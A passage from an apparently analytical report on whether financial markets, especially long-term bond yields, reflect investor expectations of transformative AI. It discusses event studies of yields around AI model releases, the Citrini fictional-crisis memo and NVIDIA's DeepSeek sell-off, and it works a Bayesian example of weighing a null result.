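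The pattern fits investors who forecast profits carefully for about five years and use a rule of thumb after that. Share analysts also usually publish profit forecasts for no more than five years ahead. But the statistical evidence is limited, because populations change slowly and even 65 years of data contain few independent episodes. The main result is only marginally significant when DellaVigna and Pollet control for differences between years. They also can't rule out that the extra return compensates investors for some risk the study didn't measure.

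If investors overlook children who have already been born, they could easily overlook a disputed forecast about AI in the 2040s. Suppose bond investors also look only five years ahead. Yields in October 2026 would then contain information about transformative AI arriving before late 2031, but not about later dates. A high chance of arrival in those five years would raise the 30-year yield even if investors assumed nothing unusual could happen afterwards.

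Bond investors may have a longer horizon than people who buy shares in toy companies, but a pension fund that buys a 30-year bond to match a promised pension doesn't have to forecast economic growth over those 30 years.

### NVIDIA and DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, NVIDIA's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any US company. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built AI models that competed with the best American ones and claimed to have trained them very cheaply.

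Most of the facts were at least a week old. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that attracted the attention, on 20 January, with a paper explaining how it worked. On 26 December, it had claimed that the final training run of an earlier model, V3, cost about $5.6 million. Yet NVIDIA's shares rose over the week of R1's release. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

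This looks like EntreMed on a far larger scale, and NVIDIA was one of the most closely studied companies in the world. But part of the delay can be explained. Outside experts needed a few days to test R1 and judge whether the cost claims were plausible. The app's popularity was also new information, because it showed that customers would switch to a cheap Chinese product. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners had also announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which was good news for NVIDIA. These reasons explain a delay of a week better than a delay of a month.

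NVIDIA's shares recovered more than two-fifths of the loss the next day, which suggests that investors were very unsure what DeepSeek's results meant for the company. Cheaper AI lets developers do the same work with fewer chips, but it also makes more uses of AI worthwhile, so total demand for chips could rise or fall.

The episode shows that traders had a model of AI that included chip sales, training costs and competition from China, but not that they had a model of transformative AI. If anything, a cheaper route to advanced AI should have shortened their timelines. But a trader who cares only about NVIDIA's profits over the next few years can sell the shares without having a timeline.

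### A fictional crisis in 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond by automating more jobs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its October 2026 peak. A preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction".

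The next day the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7%. Several companies named in the memo fell much further. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, according to Insider.gr's *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade σε μετοχές εταιρειών delivery*, a Greek report from the following day. Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported falls of more than 8% for the same four, perhaps because it used prices from a different time of day. Uber, Visa and Mastercard fell at least 3%.

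In his Mercatus Center interview, Basil Halperin called the episode "a remarkable showing" of how forward-looking markets are. He said investors try to predict two, five, 10 or 20 years ahead, and estimated that the average payment from shares, weighted by its value, is 10 or 20 years away.

The opposite reading is at least as plausible. The memo was fiction and announced no new facts. Attentive investors should already have considered whether AI agents could take business from delivery apps and card companies, so a story about it should not have moved prices. If prices fell because of the memo, they had not fully reflected that possibility on the previous Friday. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage Jonestrading, told Bloomberg that the market had been resilient to actual bad news, and now "a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin".

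Halperin also found the memo's economics unconvincing. He pointed out that somebody has to receive the income from everything the economy produces, and somebody has to spend it. If he is right, investors sold shares in response to a weak argument, which is little evidence that prices weigh distant outcomes well. Shares are long-lived, and most of their value can come from distant profits, but that doesn't show that investors forecast profits 20 years ahead. They may estimate those profits with a rule of thumb, as in the demographic study.

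The memo may not have moved markets, because other news could also explain the sell-off. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* also mentions new US tariffs and Anthropic's announcement that its AI could help with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, which sells the computers that run much of that software, fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000. Insider.gr also mentions a warning about bankruptcies among software companies from Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. Halperin's interviewer, David Beckworth, said that markets had "allegedly" responded to the memo.

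The best evidence for a link is which shares fell. Tariffs and COBOL have no obvious connection to DoorDash, but the memo described AI-built competitors displacing it. DoorDash's co-founder, Andy Fang, responded publicly to the memo, saying that the ground was shifting under the industry. Market commentators blamed the memo, and DePorre (2026) called it the primary reason for the selling. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because Citrini Research chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and those might have fallen on any day when investors were nervous about AI. The fall in the whole index is much harder to attribute to the memo, since only 27% of shares rose that day and tariffs affect most companies.

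The sizes of the falls give another clue. Suppose the memo caused the entire 1% fall in the S&P 500, and that the index would lose 38% in Citrini's scenario and nothing otherwise. Investors then needed to raise the probability of the scenario by only 2.6 percentage points:

0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%

The same change in beliefs can't explain the fall in DoorDash's share price. Even if the scenario made the shares worthless, a 2.6-point increase in its probability would lower their price by only 2.6%, less than half of the actual fall. Investors seem to have reacted more to the threat to particular businesses than to the story of economic collapse. That makes sense, because analysts already consider competition when they value delivery companies.

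Fear of AI was also widespread before the memo appeared. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020 and warned office workers to be afraid. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay received 85 million views on X. Software, insurance and logistics shares had already fallen on worries about AI. Investors therefore already knew about the subject when Citrini Research worked out a chain of consequences and named the companies at the end of it. Somebody has to do this kind of work before prices can reflect a conclusion.

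A trader could also have sold because they expected other people to panic, without changing any of their own beliefs about AI. In that case, too, no new fact would have caused the fall.

On balance, the episode shows that large companies' share prices can respond to an imagined future, and that some of those prices probably hadn't reflected it before. It is weak evidence about 30-year forecasts, because Citrini's crisis was just over two years away, well within the five years that investors seem to consider, and involved neither extinction nor growth of 30% a year.

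### What investors say about AI

Published forecasts are more direct evidence of what investors have modelled, because an author has to state the outcome. In October 2026 Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, predicted that the AI spending boom would probably end in early 2028. He expects the S&P 500 to fall 30% and technology shares 40%, according to 董's Chinese report on his research, *AI崩盘终极推演*. The loss of investment would reduce US GDP by about 2 percentage points and eliminate around 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres.

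Perkins's detailed analysis covers borrowing, the cost of replacing ageing equipment, and AI laboratories' reliance on a few customers for revenue. Perkins also cites estimates that the industry needs annual revenue of $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times the current level, to justify its spending. But Perkins treats AI as an investment boom like earlier ones. Even the revenue target, which Perkins considers almost unreachable, equals less than a tenth of current US GDP. The industry could meet it without the economy growing at anywhere near 30%.

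The consultancy Capital Economics has a similar view. According to *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026), the firm expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, reducing GDP. It predicts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak.

These are central forecasts, so Perkins could give transformative AI a 10% chance by 2040 and still publish the same prediction for 2028. His research shows that professional investors receive careful analysis of AI, but not whether they have considered the outcomes that would push real interest rates far above normal.

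Trading firms do respond to more extreme scenarios when a story becomes famous enough. Four days after Citrini's memo, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, had published a rebuttal in which it accused the memo's believers of ignoring basic macroeconomics. This is good evidence that people at a firm whose trades affect prices had thought about AI and mass unemployment by late February 2026. It is weaker evidence that they had done so before the memo, and a firm can reject a collapse in consumer spending without rejecting explosive growth.

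Surveys of fund managers have mostly covered valuations. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey, about half of the respondents thought AI shares were in a bubble. A manager who expects transformative AI within ten years could give that answer, for instance if they think competition will keep AI companies' profits small. Another could see no bubble and expect only a good decade for software. The answers measure attention to AI shares and can't be converted into a timeline for transformative AI.

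In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr that charted future living standards under several scenarios. In one, superhuman AI ends scarcity, and in another, it leads to human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving either scenario much weight, and they gave no probability for either. The article shows that economists in the Federal Reserve system had considered these outcomes, but it doesn't show that bond traders had.

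Other central bank research, such as Christensen and Rudebusch's work on AI news and the Dallas Fed's work on AI companies' bonds, does not show whether investors have considered transformative AI. An investor can use this research to trade Treasuries without forming any view about AI in 2040.

Conclusive evidence that investors consider transformative AI would be a document in which one of them states a probability, a date and a trade based on them. For example, a pension fund might write that it sees a 5% chance of economic growth above 15% a year by 2040 and therefore holds fewer 30-year bonds. Even a probability of 0.1% would be informative, because it would show that an investor had considered the outcome and judged it very unlikely.

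### A checklist for judging attention

Someone who wants to know whether a price reflects thought about an unusual outcome can look for the following signs.

| Sign | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| The price moves within hours or days of a new fact | Strong evidence that traders had modelled that effect on that asset, provided that no other news explains the move |
| The price moves only when somebody publicises old facts | Strong evidence of earlier neglect, but weaker if traders needed time to check the facts |
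| Exposed companies diverge while the overall market stays flat | Good evidence that some traders have modelled the direct effects, and little evidence about the wider economy |
| Public long-range forecasts predict later returns | Strong evidence that investors ignore distant events, if the pattern holds over decades and isn't a reward for risk |
| Investors publish forecasts about AI without mentioning explosive growth or extinction | Weak evidence of neglect, because most forecasts cover only the next few years and the likeliest outcome |
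| Investors publish a probability of transformative AI and trade on it | The best evidence of attention, in proportion to the money they control |

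## Testing how bond yields move when AI models are released

AI laboratories release new models on known dates, so researchers can use an event study to test whether bond yields move differently around those dates than at other times. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran the main event study of AI and interest rates, and have revised it several times since July 2025. They found that long-term yields tend to fall around releases. Under the consumption-smoothing rule, yields should rise if the releases make investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

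### Why a change is easier to interpret than a level

With a baseline of 3%, the real yield of about 3.5% in October 2026 implied a 14% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. With a baseline of 1.6%, it implied a 43% chance. If news about AI had then lowered the yield to 3.4%, the first estimate would have fallen by 2.6 percentage points and the second by 1.7. The choice of baseline therefore changes the estimate of the probability investors assign by 29 points, but changes the estimate of how far the news moved that probability by less than one point.

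The baseline matters little here because population ageing and pension funds' demand for bonds hardly change in a few weeks. Subtracting the yield before the news from the yield afterwards removes their effects, whatever their size. But an event study can't measure the level of investors' beliefs. A 30-year yield falls by 0.1 points whether investors lower their probability of transformative AI from 40% to 38% or from 4% to 1%.

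Faster influences remain. An inflation report or a Federal Reserve meeting in the same weeks can move yields by more than any AI model does. Suppose such news typically moves a yield by 0.3 points over the weeks around a release. A single release can't then reveal an effect of 0.1 points. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces the noise to

0.3 / √30 ≈ 0.055 points

which is just small enough for the effect to be visible. Averaging helps only if the other news has no systematic connection with the release dates.

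### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 31 releases, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi included major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose these laboratories because they ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The releases fall on 30 dates, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on the same day, 14 March 2023. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

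The study uses two windows around each release, one covering 15 trading days (about three weeks) on each side and the other covering 30. Both start before the release because outsiders sometimes see a model early. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Some releases disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. More than 1,900 forecasters had predicted when a single AI system would pass a difficult Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi labelled a release "faster" if the median predicted date moved earlier in the 15 trading days on each side of the release, and "slower" if it moved later. There were 17 "faster" release dates and 13 "slower" ones.

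Another Metaculus question, about when world output will grow by more than 30% in a year, covers an outcome much closer to transformative AI, but it had only 144 participants in June 2026.

Many of the windows overlap. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day:

Δyₜ = Σ α(days since release) + εₜ

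Here Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day *t*, α is the typical effect a given number of days before or after a release, and ε is everything else. A day that comes three days after one release and ten days before another has two α's. Adding the α's from the first day of the window to the last gives the total change around a typical release.

### Three tests against chance

Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to find out how easily chance could produce their results.

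- **Permutation test.** They picked random "placebo" dates, keeping the number in each calendar year the same as the number of real releases, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. If the change around the real releases is more extreme than almost all the placebo results, chance is a poor explanation. This assumes that releases fall at random within a year.
- **Time-shift test.** Laboratories may hurry to respond to each other, so real releases can come in clusters that random dates lack. This test keeps the real dates and slides the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs data from long after each release, so it uses only the 22 dates before 8 July 2025.
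- **Rank-correlation test.** They ranked the dates by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings. Shuffling one ranking at random shows how much agreement chance would produce.

Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases were unrelated to yields and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

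Andrews and Farboodi ran the tests on seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. If the 12 results were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. To correct for this in the permutation and time-shift tests, they compared the most extreme change across all 12 bonds with the most extreme change in each placebo calculation.

### Yields fall around good news about AI

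Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the only reason. These are the p-values after correction for multiple tests:

| Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
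| All releases, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| "Faster" releases, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster" releases, time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| "Slower" releases, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| "Slower" releases, time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence for an effect across all releases is modest. Each test was run with two windows, which can be corrected for by doubling the smaller p-value in each row. The pooled permutation p-value then rises to 0.078, which is not significant at the 5% level, while the p-value for "faster" releases rises to 0.014 and remains significant.

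A significant result for one group and an insignificant result for another don't prove that the groups differ. The rank correlation tests this more directly. With the 15-day window, the correlation for ten-year TIPS is 0.61, so yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward by more. With the 30-day window, it drops to 0.22 and is no longer significant. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the longer window includes more unrelated news, which would weaken the correlation even if the relationship were real. A chance correlation would also weaken, so the drop is consistent with either explanation.

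The prices of ordinary Treasuries also rose relative to TIPS of the same maturity, though the rise was only marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more. A change in extinction risk would not affect this relative price, so Andrews and Farboodi reject the idea that yields fell only because investors became less worried about extinction or less hopeful of a world in which money no longer matters. The rise suggests that investors expected lower long-run inflation.

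### Shares and trading volume barely respond

Share prices moved much less clearly than bond yields. The S&P 500 and NVIDIA mostly tracked the average for the placebo dates, around both "faster" and "slower" releases. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reported in 2025 that the S&P 500 had risen modestly after releases, but share prices rose over most of this period, so the index would probably have done so after most dates.

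Bonds respond while NVIDIA's shares do not, which is odd because NVIDIA's investors have a more obvious reason to follow AI releases. Shares may be too volatile for this test. If they respond to discount rates like a 20-year bond, a fall of 0.1 percentage points would raise their prices by about 2%. Suppose the S&P 500's returns have a standard deviation of 16% a year. The standard deviation over a 60-day window is then about 8%, and the standard error of the average over 30 independent windows is about 1.4%, so the test could easily miss a 2% rise. NVIDIA is far more volatile than the index, so the test could miss an even larger response in its shares.

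Treasury trading volume showed no systematic change around either kind of release. This doesn't rule out a response, because prices can move without much trading, but it means volume provides no separate evidence that bond traders reacted to the releases. Yields on investment-grade corporate bonds fell around "faster" releases much as Treasury yields did, but this adds little evidence because corporate yields normally follow Treasury yields.

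### What the falls would mean in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the consumption-smoothing rule to turn the fall in yields into a change in beliefs. They work with forward rates, the interest rates for future periods that today's bond prices imply. For example, the prices of ten-year and 20-year TIPS imply a real rate for lending that starts in ten years and ends in 20. In the model, the forward rate for a period starting in ten years and lasting *n* years is roughly

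f = constant + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²n

where δ is the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance), μ is expected growth, γ is risk aversion and σ² measures uncertainty about AI's effect on growth. A change in δ or μ moves all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty has a larger effect on longer periods, because a mistake about the growth rate compounds each year.

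They compared changes in forward rates around releases with changes around all dates in the sample. The whole curve fell by 0.098 percentage points, and only about 1% of placebo calculations gave a larger fall. Its slope hardly changed, so the model gives little role to uncertainty. There are then two simple explanations for the average release:

- Investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, if γ = 2 (0.098 / 2).
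- Investors lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

A mix of the two would also fit. Over 30 releases, the totals are 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of annual probability. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find these numbers surprisingly large. They also find some of the model's assumptions implausible, including that people can insure against every risk.

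Simple checks support their doubts. Under the first explanation, an investor who expected 2% growth in November 2022 would expect only about 0.5% by the end of 2025, unless other news had raised the forecast. The second explanation requires investors to have started with an annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance of at least 2.93%, since a probability can't fall below zero. That amounts to about a 45% chance between years 10 and 30, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

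The estimated falls are also hard to reconcile with the actual path of yields. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, but the 30-year real yield rose by more than one point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so other news would have had to push it up by over four points. Part of the three points is double counting, because the same fall can appear in several overlapping windows.

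The falls can also be interpreted without the model. Several of the mechanisms described earlier let yields fall when investors expect faster growth, and Kung, Lustig and Paron proposed one of them in The Two Cents to explain these falls.

### The more pessimistic versions of 2025

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and reported average falls in bond yields of nearly 0.12 points. Andrews and Farboodi suggested in the abstract that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on the economy. They gave the study its present title when they revised it in September 2025.

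That revision used 17 release dates from five laboratories, including DeepSeek, and 15 of them had complete 15-day windows. The median fall in yields was over 0.1 points for most Treasury maturities. The p-value was 0.038 for both ordinary 30-year Treasuries and 30-year TIPS. Using the simple model, Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the average release lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.208 points, or expected growth by 0.208/γ points. The estimate per release has since halved and the number of dates has doubled, so the implied total for extreme outcomes has only fallen from 3.12 points to 2.93. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different bonds and maturities.

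In the September version, yields moved by about the usual amount around releases, but more often downwards. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves, some up and some down. For 30-year Treasuries, the p-value for the size of the moves, ignoring direction, was 0.764. This result calls for caution, because if releases gave bond investors important news, yields should have moved by more than they do in an ordinary month.

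Andrews told MIT Sloan that he found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers and hold back consumption, or expect its gains to go mainly to entrepreneurs, but said they had no specific evidence for either story. (The article says at one point that bond prices fell. Yields fell, so prices rose.)

The pessimistic interpretation spread quickly. The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract by Andrews and Farboodi and answered the question in its title with "No". *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an article for a wider audience, described financial markets as combining the views of many sophisticated investors who risk money on their beliefs. But critics of the interest-rate argument dispute whether the investors who set bond prices have any views about transformative AI.

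The 2026 version interprets the falls in yields more cautiously. It presents the pessimistic interpretation as one of several and says the data cannot distinguish between them. The main new evidence is the split between "faster" and "slower" releases, which makes disappointment with AI progress a less likely cause of the falls.

In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found that Metaculus forecasts of "weakly general" AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts of general AI, a more demanding standard, showed no clear change. The 2026 version of their paper divides the releases using the general AI question. That choice is reasonable, but researchers who can choose among several questions, windows and sets of laboratories have more chances to find a pattern. The correction for multiple tests covers the 12 bonds but not these choices.

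### Open and closed models move yields in opposite directions

Nearly all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning the developer kept the trained model private and sold access to it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or modify, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. It covered 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025.

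| Change in 30-year yields over 15 trading days each side | Ordinary Treasuries | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | Down 0.13–0.18 points | Down 0.07–0.10 points |
| Open releases | Up 0.11–0.15 points | Up 0.07–0.09 points |
| Difference between them | 0.27–0.30 points | 0.15–0.18 points |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The most reliable result is the difference between open and closed releases, with p-values below 0.01 for Treasuries and between 0.01 and 0.04 for TIPS. The evidence that yields rise around open releases is weaker, because in one set of placebo tests most of the rise was within the range that chance would produce 90% of the time. Björkegren also found that his 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 91–92% of the time, so his p-values are slightly too low.

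These results make it harder to interpret the falls in yields as a response to AI progress in general. Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. If investors had simply updated their AI timelines, yields should have moved in the same direction both times. Some AI safety researchers consider open models more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards. That could explain why yields rose around open releases, but not why they fell around closed ones.

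Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will benefit from AI and how it will spread. For example, an open model lets many companies build their own AI systems, and they might borrow to do it. Expected inflation also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, which helps explain why the difference is smaller for TIPS.

He found no consistent difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. This conflicts with the main result of the July 2026 study, although the two samples contain different laboratories and dates. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around "faster" releases and changed less around "slower" ones, but the falls were less statistically significant.

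Both studies could be right if investors respond to several features of a release. But researchers can divide a sample of 30 or 47 releases in many ways, by licence, country, quality or effect on forecasts, and some of these divisions will show a difference by chance.

### Few releases and crowded windows

With only 17 "faster" dates, one unrelated shock can affect the average. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, two trading days before the releases of GPT-4 and Claude, and investors usually buy Treasuries during a banking panic. If the panic lowered yields by half a point, it would add 0.03 points to the average fall across the 17 dates. But leaving out any single date, including that one, gives similar estimates. Leaving out any two or three still gives a fall, though for some combinations it is not statistically significant.

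The overlap between windows is a more serious problem. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days. In 2025 the average day was inside about four of these windows. Even with the shorter windows, very few days that year were outside all of them, so there was hardly any normal period for comparison.

The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect at the same distance in time, but GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 probably did not matter equally to investors. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates can mix up effects from different releases, but they prefer an imperfect correction to none.

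More than half the dates in the new version of the study come from 2025, when tariff announcements and other policy changes could also have moved yields. The 2025 versions stopped at the end of 2024 partly to avoid those events. Yields fell around "faster" releases in each of three periods (November 2022 to the end of 2023, 2024, and 2025), which makes this less of a concern, but 2024 had only three such releases.

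Andrews and Farboodi also tested other explanations by adding controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They also drew placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, government data releases and Treasury auctions, in case laboratories tend to release models near such events. The falls in yields around "faster" releases remained significant at long maturities. These checks make a coincidence of timing less likely, but they can't exclude all unrelated news from a window of six or 12 weeks.

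### Falls that begin before the release

Yields started to fall two to three weeks (10 to 15 trading days) before the average release. Leaks could explain some of this, since laboratories let outside experts test models, employees talk, and companies hint at what is coming. But most documented periods of early access were shorter. METR, for example, had early access to GPT-4.5 for a week. Björkegren also notes that a betting market on GPT-5's release date started to move only four days before the launch, although information about GPT-5's quality had been trickling out for months.

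The cause of an early fall in yields is also harder to identify. If yields dropped within an hour of an announcement, few explanations other than the announcement would be plausible. Over three weeks, bond investors receive a lot of other news, and most of the fall could come before the release.

A regular fall in yields before releases should also attract traders. A 30-year bond with a single final payment gains about 3% in value when its yield drops by 0.1 percentage points, so anyone who noticed the pattern could buy bonds whenever a major release seemed near. This buying would make yields fall earlier, leaving little to gain around the release. The pattern could last three years only if AI progress kept surprising investors in the same direction. This is possible, since many forecasters underestimated AI in these years, but chance could produce the same pattern in a small sample.

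The maturities affected are also puzzling, because TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which start at two years, around "faster" releases. At the end of 2024, Metaculus's median date for general AI was August 2033, long after a two-year bond would mature. A fall in that bond's yield more likely reflects expectations about the economy or Federal Reserve policy over the next two years. In 2025, Farboodi cited the lack of large changes in short-term yields as a sign that investors expected AI to affect consumption only after a few years. The new results weaken that argument, although forward rates beyond ten years fell too.

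### No rise after disappointing releases

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Yields did not rise around the 13 "slower" releases. None of the mechanisms that Andrews and Farboodi consider clearly predicts this asymmetry.

They suggest that the "slower" releases may not have been bad news overall. Metaculus also had a forecast of the probability that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, which rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around "faster" releases and 0.5 points around "slower" ones. A model could therefore delay the expected date of one milestone while making human-level AI before 2040 seem more likely.

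The evidence for this explanation is weak. The probability fell around one of the 13 "slower" releases, rose around three and stayed the same around nine. By autumn 2023 it was above 95% and had little room to rise, so almost all the information comes from the first few releases. If the explanation is right, yields should also fall slightly around "slower" dates, but 13 releases are too few to distinguish a small fall from no change.

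### What this implies about bond traders' attention

If the falls in yields are a real response to AI releases, some investors with enough money to affect one of the world's largest markets must be revising their valuations when AI advances, or watching others who do. That would contradict the claim that bond traders ignore AI, which is the strongest version of the argument from trader cognition.

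Bond yields could move after a model release even if traders have not modelled transformative AI. A trader who expects AI to slow wage growth and lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates might buy bonds after an impressive release without having a view on when transformative AI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take economy-wide effects of AI seriously, which fits their weaker definition of transformative AI.

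The falls in yields are also hard to see as a sign that traders expect transformative AI soon. That expectation should push yields up, unless something else outweighs it, such as a fear of becoming poorer before the economy takes off. There would be better evidence that traders have considered transformative AI if long-term forward rates repeatedly rose within a day or two of surprising AI progress, across many releases and by more than ordinary productivity growth could explain.

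## Weighing a null result

A null result is a failure to detect a signal that a hypothesis predicted. On 23 November 2026 the 30-year real interest rate was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. In the model that Chow and colleagues used, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would have pushed the rate above 8%. This gap is evidence against near-term transformative AI only if the rate would have been higher had such AI been near.

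### Four claims in one test

The prediction of high rates depends on four claims:

1. Transformative AI is near.
2. The pricing model is right, so investors who expected it would demand much higher real rates.
3. Traders have modelled the outcome.
4. Their trades reach the price.

If rates are low, at least one claim is false, but low rates alone don't show which one. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama's 1970 argument is a version with only two claims, market efficiency and the pricing theory. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the last three claims, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that all three are true. Even if transformative AI were near, there would be about a one-in-two chance that at least one of those three was false, and low rates would then be unsurprising.

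Researchers can check some of the claims separately. The fourth is the easiest, because data on positions, borrowing fees and price impact show how much money investors could put behind a belief. Internal documents, surveys and the timing of price changes can provide evidence about the third. The pricing model is only partly testable. Real rates have risen with expected growth in the past, but nobody has observed them when investors expected growth of 30%. Maresca published two models about a year apart with opposite predictions about whether rates would rise or fall. Prices can't settle the first claim without the other three, so independent evidence has to come from AI research or from waiting to see what happens.

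Andrews and Farboodi handle a similar problem in their event study by running permutation and time-shift tests, which rest on different assumptions. If both tests find an effect, a faulty assumption is a less likely explanation, because a different assumption would have to fail in each test. Comparing bonds with shares can help in the same way, since different theories link their prices to AI.

### What investors believe and what is true

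Even if the last three claims all hold, a low rate shows only that investors think transformative AI is unlikely. They could have studied all the evidence carefully and still be wrong.

Readers of the essay by Chow and colleagues argued about how to weigh a null result, using the flat share prices of early 2020 as an example. One recalled a mid-January forecasting tournament in which only one participant gave Covid-19 better than even odds of killing 10,000 people. A market that perfectly reflected those forecasters' views would have shown little sign of the coming pandemic, which killed millions.

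Another reader at first thought that investors had reacted too slowly, but changed their mind after finding that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. On that view, investors had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally, and sold once they had it.

A price can also be a good estimate of something other than the probability of an event. One reader pointed out that someone who bought the S&P 500 on 20 February 2020, as the crash was starting, was up 20% by January 2023. Investors who ignored the virus misjudged the pandemic, but they were not badly wrong about the long-run value of American companies.

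### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose "near" means within ten years and an "ordinary" 30-year real rate is one below 5%, which real rates never exceeded in the data used by Chow and colleagues. Let *a* be the chance that the traders who set the price have modelled transformative AI and can act on it.

If transformative AI is near, there are two ways for rates to look ordinary. Traders may not have modelled it or may be unable to act, which has probability 1 − a. Or they may have done both and rates look ordinary anyway, which the example gives a 30% chance. The total is

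P(ordinary rates | near) = (1 − a) + 0.3a

If transformative AI is not near, rates have a 95% chance of looking ordinary. All these inputs are illustrative. The 30%, for example, would follow from an 80% chance that the evidence persuades traders who study it and an 87.5% chance that their belief then raises rates (1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3).

Someone who starts with a 40% probability that transformative AI is near should then update as follows:

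- If a = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.95 ≈ 0.91, and the probability falls to about 38%.
- If a = 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.37 / 0.95 ≈ 0.39, and the probability falls to about 21%.

The same interest rate barely changes the probability in one case and halves it in the other. The next table starts from a = 0.5, which gives a probability of 31%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Resulting probability |
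|---|---|---|
| Chance that traders have modelled the outcome and can act (*a*) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 39% to 21% |
| Chance that rates look ordinary even so | 0.1 to 0.9 | 28% to 40% |
| Chance that rates look ordinary if transformative AI is not near | 0.8 to 1 | 35% to 30% |

The result is most sensitive to *a*, and mixed evidence on whether traders attend to distant outcomes leaves most of the range of *a* open. The second input, the economic theory, matters more as *a* rises. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the result from 12% to 39% when *a* = 0.9, but only from 37% to 41% when *a* = 0.2. Settling how rates respond to growth would therefore barely change the result for someone confident that bond traders ignore AI.

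The formula is slightly biased towards transformative AI, because it assumes that rates are certain to look ordinary if transformative AI is near and traders have ignored it. Deficits or a central bank could still push rates up in that case. Setting that probability to 0.95 as well changes the two answers to about 37% and 20%.

### Three nulls compared

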